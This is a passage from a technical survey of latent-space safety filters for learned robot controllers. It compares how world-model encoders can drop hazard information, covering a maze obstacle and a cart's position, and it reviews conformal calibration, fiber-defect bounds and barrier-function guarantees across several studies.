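Overlap needs only logged actions and their labels, an advantage over the fiber defect (Mootz and colleagues' measure, covered in the next section), which needs the true physical state. But k-means groups latents by distance, so it can put a safe action and a hazard in the same cell when the information that separates them contributes little to the latents' spread. High overlap is therefore weaker evidence of lost information than a direct test with the block.

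### Scene pairs

For that test, Mootz and colleagues simulated pairs of scenes with the same ball position, velocity and action. Only the block's cell differs, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. They found 1,794 such pairs and drew 600 at random. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

| Latent | Pairs in one cell | Distance within a pair | Pairs separated |
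|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 1.00 | 0.000012 | 0.00 |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.98 | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| Safety latent | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The third column gives the median distance between the two latents of a pair, as a fraction of the median distance between hazardous scenes from different pairs. Moving the block to another cell changes the planner latent by about a thousandth of a percent of that distance. The two latents still differ slightly, but the classifier's score changed by at most 0.00016 within any pair, and its filter treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing both in 484 and accepting both in 116. It therefore accepted 19% of these hazards and refused 81% of the matching safe actions.

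The safety encoder received the same images and separated 86% of the pairs, so the images contain enough information to locate the block. The planner latent's omission of the block is therefore encoder loss. And because everything except the block is equal within a pair, the test can't reward a latent for tracking something that merely tends to accompany the block. (Every pair turns on the block's position, so 86% is a score on hard cases and not the filter's general accuracy.)

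### A 2% bound and a 15% miss rate

Overlap describes filters with one verdict per cell, which are too crude for practical use. Mootz and colleagues tested filters that use a trained classifier, which can give different verdicts within a cell. They calibrated each filter to accept at most 2% of hazards by taking one hazard from each of 598 held-out episodes and setting the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. A new hazard then scores below the threshold with probability 11/599, or 1.8%, by the conformal argument from the rice experiment.

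| Latent | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 0.302 | 0.018 | 0.153 |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.318 | 0.021 | 0.116 |
| Safety latent | 0.161 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

All three filters come close to the target for hazards overall. But the filter on the planner latent accepts 15.3% of block hazards, which are actions that are unsafe only because of the block.

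Both figures can hold because most hazards involve walls, which never move. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hazards involve the block. If the filter misses 15 of these and 3 of the 900 wall hazards, it misses 18 in total, or 1.8%. The reported rates imply that block hazards make up at most about 12% of all hazards (0.018/0.153). This bound is approximate because Mootz and colleagues average the rates over episodes.

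The bound applies to the average miss rate over all hazards, in the proportions found in the calibration data. If the maze had more blocks and they caused half of the hazards, the filter in this example would miss nearly 8% of hazards. A designer could calibrate on block hazards alone to get a bound for them. But a filter that can't locate the block can lower its miss rate on those hazards only by refusing more actions wherever a block might be.

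The refusals are harder to interpret. When Mootz and colleagues trained the same small classifier on the ball's position and velocity alone, its filter refused 55.6% of safe actions. With the full physical state, including the block's position, it still refused 25.9%. The full state determines every label, so a perfect classifier would refuse no safe actions. The filter trained on the safety latent refused fewer, 16.1%, so refusals must also depend on how easily a small network can use its input. This probably explains some of the safety latent's advantage over the planner latent, so the scene pairs and the block hazards are better evidence of what each latent contains.

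The advantage also depends on how many misses the designer tolerates. At a target miss rate of 0.2%, the filters on the planner latent and the jointly trained latent refused about two thirds of safe actions, while the filter on the safety latent refused 28%. At a target of 20%, all three refused about 4%.

### The ball on its way to a goal

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes. An episode ended at the goal, at the first contact, or after 60 actions. The first two columns of results cover only the 109 episodes in which the start and the goal lay on the same side of the block. The contacts cover all 150.

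| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Full physical state | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Planner latent | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Jointly trained latent | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Safety latent | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

With the filter on the safety latent, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter, and contacts fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The other two latents gave even fewer contacts, 4% and 1%, mostly because their filters so often kept the ball from making progress. The jointly trained latent had the fewest, but contact rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a latent because a filter can lower it by stopping the ball from moving.

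Longer travel, which gives the ball more chances to hit something, may not fully explain the 6% rate of wall contacts with the safety latent. The filter on the full state let the ball reach just as many goals with half as many wall contacts. The difference is about nine episodes against four or five, so it may be chance. The calibration doesn't cover these runs because it used random actions, and a planner heading for a goal proposes different ones. Mootz and colleagues list the extension to planned actions as future work.

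### Why the block disappeared

The world model's loss includes endpoint inverse dynamics, but the theorem behind that loss guarantees only that the latent state keeps what actions can affect, and pushing the ball never moves the block. This is the most likely reason the latent state does not keep the block, though it is an interpretation that Mootz and colleagues did not test. The encoder's input may also have contributed. Besides images, the encoder receives the ball's position and velocity as numbers, which already show most of what the pushes did, so training does little to make it use the images.

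It is less clear why adding the labels to the world model's loss helped so little. The safety encoder kept the block after training on the same labels, so the labels contain enough signal. The other losses may have outweighed the label loss, although keeping a block that never moves during an episode should add almost nothing to the prediction loss. The encoders' architecture may also explain the result. Both world models use a vision transformer, while the safety encoder is a convolutional network, which often learns faster from small datasets. Mootz and colleagues did not train a world model with a convolutional encoder or a safety encoder with a transformer, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

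They also tried only one weight for the label loss. A weight of 10 or 100 might have kept information about the block in the latent, but perhaps made planning worse. They trained the planner latent and the jointly trained latent once each, and the safety latent three times. A single run can show that a latent can lose all information about the block, but it is not enough to rank training methods reliably.

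Other differences between the designs probably matter less. The safety encoder had an extra training target, related to braking time, that the other two lacked. In the planner test, its filter used the classifier trained together with the encoder. That classifier rejects more safe actions (19.4%) and separates fewer pairs (79%) than the one in the earlier tables, so this choice didn't favor the safety encoder. All encoders and classifiers were trained on an earlier version of the labels, which left out contacts during the pushes themselves.

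The experiment is strong evidence that a world model can plan well in a maze while its latent state omits a visible obstacle, and that a second encoder can recover the obstacle. Because it covers only one environment, one world model and one weight, it is weak evidence against joint training in general.

### Starting from a pretrained vision network

In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) used networks pretrained on large image collections as encoders for safety filters. They either froze each network or fine-tuned it with the filter's own training signal. Fine-tuning resembles the separate-encoder design, because a world model trained to predict the original features no longer fits the changed ones.

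The table gives results for a compact summary vector from DINOv2, the paper's most consistent encoder. Each entry is the average number of time steps in violation per episode. The share of episodes that reached the task's goal is in brackets.

| Task | No filter | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid puts an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl | 4.98 (36%) | 1.28 (34%) | 0.42 (44%) |
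| Car steers around two obstacles | 8.18 (98%) | 4.96 (98%) | 0.60 (98%) |
| Car drives to a goal among hazards | 61.06 (100%) | 48.62 (44%) | 30.68 (26%) |

Across three tasks and six encoders, fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons. In the task with two obstacles, filters built on four of the five frozen pretrained encoders led to more violations than using no filter.

As in the maze, training an encoder on the safety task helped in these experiments. But the effect on caution differed, since fine-tuning lowered the share of goals reached for five of the six encoders in the third task, whereas the safety latent's filter in the maze refused less. Tabbara and colleagues did not calibrate their filters to a common miss rate, so a drop in both violations and goals reached could come from a better latent, a stricter threshold or both. Comparing filters at the same miss rate,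 as Mootz and colleagues do, removes this ambiguity.

Tabbara and colleagues also compared the filters with classifiers that judge whether the current image shows a failure. A good classifier did not guarantee a good filter. In the third task, the output of a classifier on fine-tuned DINOv2 patch features had a correlation of 0.93 with the true safety signal, compared with 0.79 for a classifier on VC-1, a network designed for robotics. But the DINOv2 filter had 35.8 violations per episode and the VC-1 filter had 19.4, while both reached similar shares of goals. One possible reason is that the classifier only has to recognize contact that is already happening, while the filter also has to recognize when contact has become unavoidable.

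Tabbara and colleagues suggest that the size of the patch features is another reason. These features contain about 75,000 numbers, and a value function is hard to learn in so many dimensions. The compact DINOv2 vector discards much of this information and gave a better filter in most of their comparisons.

### A hazard that someone names later

All of these designs require the designer to know the hazard before training. If someone declares wet patches on the floor off limits a month later, the designer has to retrain the safety encoder on new labels.

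Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user specify the hazard while the robot is running, by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. Their filter has four parts:

1. The frozen encoder of a world model turns the user's image and the current observation into latents.
2. A small network, the projector, maps both to a new space, in which the angle between them measures how similar the two situations are.
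3. Conformal calibration on labeled pairs of images sets the similarity that counts as a failure.
4. A value function estimates how close the robot will come to the forbidden situation even if it does its best to stay away. It learns with images drawn at random from the training data as the forbidden ones.

On the simulated car, a filter that compared the world model's latents directly classified 48% of unsafe states as safe. With the projector, the figure was 8.2%, compared with 4.1% for a filter built for one fixed obstacle. So the world model's latent contained the car's position, but distances in the latent did not correspond to distances on the ground.

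The projector learned from pairs of images labeled with the distance between the car's positions, so its training didn't require it to keep the car's heading. When Agrawal and colleagues gave the value function only projected latents, the car stayed safe in 50.4% of runs from starting points where safety was possible, compared with 92.4% with the original latents. This is the failure described at the start, in which a latent determines "touching" but not "bound to touch". A safety encoder can fail in the same way if its labels describe only the present. The maze labels, by contrast, cover the braking that follows each action, and the encoder receives the ball's velocity directly.

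In a test with a real robot arm that swept sweets across a table, Agrawal and colleagues compared their adjustable filter with three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When the user's image showed sweets between two of these regions, only the adjustable filter recognized the danger.

Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge two limits to this flexibility. The user's image has to resemble something in the world model's training data, and the projector needs detailed labels. The designer's choice of labels also limits which hazards the user can specify. In both experiments the labels were positions, so the user could choose where the forbidden region lay but could not use a picture of a hot pan to mark heat as a hazard.

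The projector also works on the latent, so it can't restore what the encoder has dropped. Given the planner latent from the maze, it would produce almost the same constraint for pictures of the block in two different cells. A designer who expects new hazards therefore has a reason to keep a broadly trained encoder, such as one that reconstructs images, even if a safety encoder does better on the known hazards.

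### A hazard that the data never contained

Some hazards have no labels because nobody has ever recorded them. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on drives in which the car never entered a certain rectangular region. When the model simulated driving into that region, the next predicted image showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions classifies the region as safe.

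This error is hard to catch by checking the latent alone, because the predicted latent looks like an ordinary one. Seo and colleagues check the step that led to it. They train several predictors on the same data, each of which outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next latent. The uncertainty u is the entropy of the pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. When the predictors give narrow distributions in different places, u is large, which suggests that the data never covered this step. A random outcome doesn't by itself make u large, because if every predictor gives the same wide distribution, u is zero.

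The filter then uses a new margin in its recursion,

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ℓ(z) is the usual margin for known failures, ε is the highest uncertainty that counts as familiar, and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the robot enters a known failure or an unfamiliar situation, so the backup policy learns to avoid both.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on ordinary held-out recordings, since an unseen hazard has no recorded failures like those used in the rice experiment. The guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes familiar motion for unfamiliar, but it doesn't bound how many new hazards the filter misses.

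In a version of the car task with only safe drives in the data, this filter had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 0.94, compared with 0.77 for a filter that checked only whether the latent itself was unusual. Seo and colleagues then tested a simulated arm from 1,000 starting positions. The arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one.

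| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Total uncertainty, in the third row, also includes randomness that the predictors agree on. Using it prevented slightly more failures but stopped the arm far more often. Subtracting this randomness gave the highest rate of safe success, although one attempt in five still failed.

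The same subtraction could hide the block in the maze. The uncertainty u is a function of the latent and the action, so on the planner latent it would be nearly identical for both scenes of a pair. Predictors that receive this latent have no information about why the ball sometimes stops. With enough data, they would all learn that it sometimes does, and the subtraction would remove their shared uncertainty as chance. Nobody has run this test, but the proposition on contaminated fibers covers alarms based on u. A new object raises u only if the encoder responds to it.

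Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. Their method also assumes that no visual distractions appear while the robot is running, so an unusual shadow could stop the arm. The arm would not stop for a hazard that the encoder ignores.

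## A cart on a track and the guarantees a lossy latent allows

Conformal calibration limits how often a filter misses a hazard, averaged over cases like those in the calibration data. Control engineers usually want a proof that a system will stay safe if it starts safe. A proof about a latent state holds for the physical system only if the encoder meets certain conditions.

### From the latent to the machine

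Let h(x) be a number that is zero or more exactly when the physical state x is safe. A certificate is a function φ of the latent for which φ(z) ≥ 0 should guarantee h(x) ≥ 0. The usual candidate is a barrier function, which has to satisfy

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ

along every motion of the latent model, for some fixed rate α > 0. The closer φ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

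Latent models are rarely exact. Lutkus and colleagues compare how fast the latent really moves with how fast the model predicts it will move, and call the largest difference γ (not the discount of earlier sections). If φ changes by at most L per unit of distance in latent space, the model error can lower dφ/dt by at most Lγ. On the real system, therefore,

dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ

The right-hand side is zero when φ = −σ, where σ = Lγ/α, so φ can fall below zero but not below −σ. Lutkus and colleagues prove that the physical system stays safe if it starts with φ ≥ −σ and every latent with φ ≥ −σ is in the latent safe set, meaning that no unsafe state maps to that latent.

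Lutkus and colleagues illustrate this with two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The controlled vehicle can drive in any direction, and the other moves in a straight line at speed 1. Their positions and headings make six numbers. The encoder, which was written by hand, reduces these to three: the vehicles' relative position (two numbers) and the controlled vehicle's heading. The latent model receives the other vehicle's heading separately.

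The barrier is the distance between the vehicles minus 5, so L is 1. An unmodeled disturbance can push the controlled vehicle at a speed of up to 1, so γ is also 1. With α = 2, the margin σ is 0.5, so the distance can fall no lower than 4.5. In the simulation, the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, and the original controller would have brought them too close. With the barrier, the controlled vehicle stayed far enough away and still reached its goal.

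This encoder discards where the two vehicles are on the plane but keeps the distance between them. The latent therefore determines the predicate, so the margin only has to cover the model's error.

Even a small model error can greatly weaken a guarantee when the encoder is learned. Lutkus and colleagues also trained a two-number latent for a cart and pole, this time to prove stability. They used a function that measures how far the latent is from balance, and the guarantee applies when this function starts at 6.71 or less. The model error was only 0.0183, but the theorem guarantees that the function falls only to about 3.13. Calculating the error's effect directly gave 1.93. They estimated these constants on a grid, so the example illustrates the theorem but does not rigorously verify the controller.

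### An exact model that misses the danger

The theorem's condition on the latent safe set rules out fibers that mix safe and unsafe states. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues ask what happens without it. They add motion to the two-coordinate example from the first section:

dx₁/dt = u + c x₂

dx₂/dt = b x₁ − a x₂

The encoder keeps only x₁, so z = x₁, and the safety function is h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂. If c = 0, the hidden coordinate x₂ never affects x₁. If a is negative, x₂ grows on its own.

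With a = −1, ℓ = 0.5 and no input, two runs that start at x₁ = 0 both have a latent of 0 throughout. In the first, x₂ also starts at 0, so nothing moves and the safety value h stays at 1. In the second, x₂ starts at 0.01 and grows as 0.01eᵗ, so h = 1 − 0.005eᵗ, which falls to zero after 5.3 seconds and to −109 after ten.

The latent model dz/dt = u is exact, so γ and σ are zero. The function 1 − z satisfies the barrier inequality for every α. Its value stays at 1 throughout the second run, even as that run becomes arbitrarily unsafe.

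No monitor that receives only latents and inputs can distinguish the two runs. Both runs produce the same latents and inputs at every moment, so any calculation on them gives the same result, even one that uses the whole history or checks for prediction errors. The monitor must therefore either raise a false alarm in the first run or miss the failure in the second. The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues remains correct but doesn't apply here, because every fiber contains an unsafe state and the latent safe set is therefore empty.

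The failure requires all three of these properties: x₂ never affects the latent, x₂ grows without bound, and safety keeps falling as x₂ grows. If c is nonzero, one can recover x₂ as (dz/dt − u)/c, although with c = 0.01 this multiplies any measurement noise by 100. If a is positive and x₁ is bounded, x₂ stays bounded. If safety levels off as x₂ grows, as in h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ tanh(x₂), then x₂ can lower h by at most ℓ. In that case 1 − z − ℓ is a valid certificate, even though x₂ still grows without affecting the latent.

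How the hidden variable changes over time therefore matters, as well as how much information is missing. The measure Kim and colleagues applied to the wax and its temperature concerns the label at a single moment, so it can give the same score to a hidden variable that decays and one that grows.

A cart and pole can fail in almost the same way. Suppose the track extends 2 m to either side of the center, so h = 1 − |p|/2 for a cart at position p. An encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity can predict its own latent perfectly, because without friction the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or velocity. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with the pole tilted 0.1 radians in the same direction. One cart started at rest in the center, and the other started 1.5 m out, moving outward at 0.5 m/s. The latents and forces were identical throughout, but the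 first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

### The fiber defect

A certificate has one value on each fiber, while true safety can vary along it. To measure the variation, Mootz and colleagues pick a reference state x_z on each fiber and define the fiber defect as

D(z) = sup [h(x_z) − h(x)], over all reachable states x with latent z

The defect is the largest amount by which a state on the fiber can be less safe than the reference state. It is zero if safety is constant along the fiber, and infinite in the example of the two runs.

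The designer must also calibrate the barrier so that φ(z) ≤ h(x_z) on every reachable fiber. Let D be the largest defect on any of these fibers. For a system that starts with φ ≥ −σ, every later state x with latent z then satisfies

h(x) ≥ h(x_z) − D(z) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(σ + D)

The first step uses the definition of the defect, the second uses the calibration, and the third uses the result that φ never falls below −σ. The model-error margin σ covers wrong predictions, and the fiber-defect margin D covers merged states. A better predictor can reduce σ, but it doesn't change D if the encoder and the reachable states stay the same.

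Because −(σ + D) is at most zero, the bound limits how unsafe the system can become but doesn't rule out unsafe states. To rule them out, the designer can enforce the stricter barrier φ − σ − D, but must first check that this barrier also satisfies the barrier inequality.

Mootz and colleagues work through a stable version of the two-coordinate system. They set b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, apply no input, hold x₁ at 0.5 and let x₂ start anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8. The barrier 1 − z is then always 0.5. With a = 0.8, x₂ settles at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so its highest value is the starting value of 0.8. If x₂ = 0 is the reference, the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the floor for this latent is φ − D = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A run that starts at x₂ = 0.8 has exactly this safety value, so no certificate could promise more. (The general bound, −(σ + D), gives only −0.4 because it allows for φ falling to zero.)

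The same formula gives the floor for other values of a.

| a | Highest x₂ | Barrier | Defect | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | no limit | 0.5 | infinite | none |

The barrier is the same in every row, so its value gives no warning that the floor has dropped below zero.

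Computing the defect exactly requires the least safe reachable state on every fiber. Mootz and colleagues also prove a bound that avoids this search. Suppose differences in the hidden coordinates shrink at a rate of at least a, the coordinates start within a distance V₀ of zero, and the visible part of the system pushes them at a speed of at most κ. They then stay within V₀ + κ/a of zero. If h changes by at most L_V per unit of distance along a fiber,

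D ≤ 2L_V (V₀ + κ/a)

For the stable example, this bound is 2 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.625) ≈ 1.43, more than three times the true defect of 0.4. It proves that the defect is finite, but using it would lower the floor from 0.1 to about −0.93.

### Hidden directions that safety can ignore

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues show almost exactly when a safety certificate still holds with a lossy latent. Let dx/dt = Ax + Bu and z = Cx, where x is the state, u is the control input, and z is the latent. Let the safety function h be a linear function of the state plus a constant. A direction in state space is hidden if a deviation along it never affects the latent. The safety function is safety-detectable if h doesn't change along any hidden direction in which deviations grow.

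If h is safety-detectable, every calibrated barrier transfers with a finite margin. If it isn't, no continuous certificate exists. Both results assume that the starting states and the visible part of the motion are bounded, and that every hidden deviation either grows or dies out. The second also assumes that the starting states include a small ball around a state whose safety doesn't increase forever.

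No certificate exists because that run's starting state can be displaced slightly, in either direction, along a hidden, growing direction on which h depends, without changing the latents. The displacements grow, and since h is linear, at any moment one of the two displaced runs is less safe than the original by an amount that has no upper limit over time. A certificate would have to stay below the lower of the two runs' safety values, but a continuous function on a bounded set of latents can't fall without limit.

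This condition is weaker than the one Toso and colleagues use for bringing a system to rest, which requires the encoder to retain every direction that doesn't decay. For example, if safety is defined by h = 1 − x₁, x₂ can grow undetected without invalidating the certificate. A designer who knows A, C and h can check the condition before training a policy or a barrier. Giving the policy a memory of past latents doesn't change the result, because the displaced runs produce identical latent histories.

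The linear result doesn't cover hidden deviations that neither grow nor die out, such as the position of a stationary obstacle. The fiber defect does, but a finite defect doesn't guarantee a useful certificate. Suppose a robot is at position p in a 10 m corridor, an obstacle may stand at any position q, and safety is h = |p − q| − 0.5. If the encoder drops q, the defect is at most 10. But the obstacle could be where the robot is, so every fiber contains a state with h = −0.5, and a valid certificate must be negative everywhere. The latent that lost the block in the maze has much the same problem.

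### Sixty encoders for one cart

Mootz and colleagues estimated both margins for learned encoders of the cart and pole. Each encoder compresses the four state variables (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) into two numbers. The training data came from 40 eight-second runs of an expert controller that receives the full state.

Mootz and colleagues trained two kinds of encoder, 30 of each, from matched random seeds. Both kinds were trained to make the latent state's motion predictable and to let a simple policy imitate the expert's force. One kind also had a third loss term, which required a linear readout to recover the cart's position from the latent. The cart left the track with one encoder trained without this term, so they excluded that encoder from the comparison of margins.

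| | Without the position term | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the position readout | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average model-error margin σ | 0.195 | 0.345 |
| Median estimated defect D | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The two groups' defects didn't overlap, but their model errors did. Model error was larger in the group with the usable bounds, though this difference could be chance. A designer who chose encoders by prediction error alone would have had no reason to prefer that group.

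The bound is usable if the barrier's highest possible value exceeds σ + D, because some latents then remain for which the bound would guarantee safety if its estimates were exact. That highest value is 1 minus the correction needed to keep the barrier below the true safety at every recorded state. With the typical figures in the table, σ + D is about 0.998 without the position term, so practically no such latents remain even before the correction is subtracted. With the position term, σ + D is about 0.38.

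The readout error averages 13.9 cm on a 4 m track, but a defect of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 m of track, because h falls by 0.5 per meter. In the worst pairs of recorded states, a cart near the center and a cart about 1.5 m away had almost the same latent.

The count of 29 out of 30 also depends on the barrier's rate, which was α = 4. With the position term, the number of usable bounds was 3 at α = 1, 19 at α = 2 and 30 at α = 8. Without the term, it was zero at every rate. A higher rate reduces σ = Lγ/α but also allows the barrier to fall faster. For 14 of the 29 encoders counted at α = 4, the barrier failed its own inequality at some recorded states, so the transfer theorem doesn't apply to them.

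These results concern what one might be able to prove, because the carts' behavior hardly differed. Of the 60 encoders, 59 kept their carts on the track in every test run, with or without the position term. The excluded encoder failed in one run, where the cart reached the end of the track, at which h is zero, while the barrier was still at 0.26. Mootz and colleagues had calibrated that barrier on the encoder's four other runs.

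The usable bounds are not certificates either, because they rely on estimates of the defect. Mootz and colleagues took the larger of two estimates, one from comparing recorded states with nearly equal latents and the other from searching along the fiber for less safe states. Both methods can overstate or understate the true defect. The researchers present the estimates as a way to diagnose encoders and did not build a filter from them.

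It is also unclear how well the method would work with cameras, because all 60 encoders received the true physical state, which image-based world models don't have. The theory covers encoders that map one state to one latent, and whether it extends to recurrent models such as Dreamer is still an open question. Unlike the overlap that Mootz and colleagues counted in the maze, the defect requires a measured value of h to estimate on real data and, for the search along fibers, the full state.

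The position term resembles the label loss that helped little in the maze, but it worked very well here. The task was much easier because the encoder received the cart's position as a number and only had to pass it on. The expert's force also depends on that position, so imitation and position readout probably favored similar latents.

### Restricting the encoder

The fiber defect assesses an existing encoder. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) instead restricts the encoder from the start to make a proof possible. Its method checks whether a system with a fixed controller will reach a goal without entering an unsafe region.

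1. They train an encoder from a restricted class of convex networks, which ensures that every fiber is a single connected set.
2. They encode sample points from each unsafe region, enclose the results in a convex outline and enlarge it until it contains the whole encoded region with a chosen confidence.
3. For each latent, they learn a set of possible next latents that covers every physical state on the fiber.
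4. They divide the latent space into cells, link each cell to all cells that might follow it, and run a standard verification algorithm on the result.

If a cell passes, every physical state that maps to it is safe and reaches the goal, with a confidence of at least 99.99% in the experiments. In the largest example, the encoder reduced a robot's two position coordinates and 24 distance readings to two numbers. The method verified about 48% of the latent space. Near an obstacle, one safe run and one unsafe run started in the same cell, and a sound method has to leave such a cell unverified.

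This method accounts for information the encoder loses. If the encoder merges safe and unsafe states, the enlarged outline marks their shared latent as unsafe. If it merges states with different futures, the set of next latents includes all of those futures. This makes the method conservative. If the encoder dropped the obstacle's position entirely, the method could verify little or nothing as safe.

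Reed and colleagues assume that the full state is observable, so their method does not cover sensor loss. They also assume that the unsafe regions are known convex sets in the state space, which suits a rectangular obstacle better than a spill. Their proof depends on a bound on the learned model's error, and that bound requires smooth dynamics. They acknowledge that a convex encoder is less expressive than an ordinary one, and they leave random noise and controller design to future work.

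### Allowing for an uncertain state

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, start from the barrier theorem of Lutkus and colleagues but assume that the robot knows its state only approximately. They surround the estimated state with a box that contains the true one, pass the whole box through the encoder, and use the lowest value of the barrier on the resulting set. For a linear barrier φ(z) = w·z + b, and a set with center m that extends by ±Gⱼ along several directions, this value is

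w·m + b − Σⱼ |w·Gⱼ|

The sum is a safety margin that adapts to the situation. In the simulation, a quadrotor carried a load on a rigid rod through a gate 1.2 m wide and high. The encoder reduced 16 state variables to eight numbers, and there was one barrier each for height, sideways clearance and swing. The average margin was 0.070 for height and 0.006 for swing, so a single fixed margin would be too small for height or needlessly large for swing.

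The quadrotor passed safely in all five scenarios with the adaptive margin, in two with a fixed margin, and in one with the estimated state alone. In 4.1% of the evaluations, the barrier was non-negative at the estimated state, but its lowest value on the set was negative. That figure counts disagreements between the two checks, not collisions.

Set evaluation covers information lost through bounded measurement error, a limited form of sensor loss, but not encoder loss. If the encoder ignores a coordinate, widening the box of possible states in that direction doesn't change the set of latents, so the barrier's lowest value stays the same. Mootz and colleagues point out that better sensors would shrink the box but leave the encoder's fibers unchanged.

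Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't yet provide formally certified safety for the physical system, because the largest model error they measured, 2.46, is too large for the margins they had reserved for any of the three barriers. One of the encoder's training targets also consisted of six safety-related quantities, including clearance from the gate, which helped it keep the information that safety depends on.

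### Calibrating the constraint checker

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) work from camera images and give only a probabilistic guarantee. They train their world model much as LeWorldModel is trained, then freeze the encoder and train a constraint checker, a small classifier that gives safer latents higher scores.

The method uses held-out data to set the checker's threshold high enough that no more than a chosen share of images showing a violation should pass. It uses the same kind of data to size an ellipsoid around each predicted latent so that it contains the true next latent with a chosen probability. The planner combines these ellipsoids into a tube around its planned path and tightens the constraint so that the checker's score stays above the threshold throughout the tube.

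The extra caution made a clear difference in two of three simulated tasks. When a robot arm had to move a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 cm, 94% of runs were safe, compared with at most 31% for versions that had the constraint but no tube. When two arms moved a rope around an obstacle, all runs were safe, compared with at most 78% without the tube and 37% for a filter based on the method of Nakamura and colleagues. In the third task, which limited the angle of an arm's joint, the Nakamura-based filter did as well as the new planner.

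The calibrated checker's guarantee covers information lost by either the sensor or the encoder, but it holds only on average. If a violating image and a harmless one share a latent, both get the same score. If enough held-out violations are like this, the threshold rises and the planner avoids the harmless latents too. A rare kind of violation may hardly affect the threshold. In the maze, for example, a filter met its overall target but missed 15% of block hazards.

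Nath and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that the latent or the controls ever leave the tube, provided that prediction errors during use resemble those in the calibration data. Safety in the physical world also depends on the checker, whose calibration images come from sampled configurations rather than from the planner's own runs. A planner that searches for paths with acceptable scores may favor latents that the checker wrongly accepts, so the share of violations the checker misses could exceed the calibrated share.
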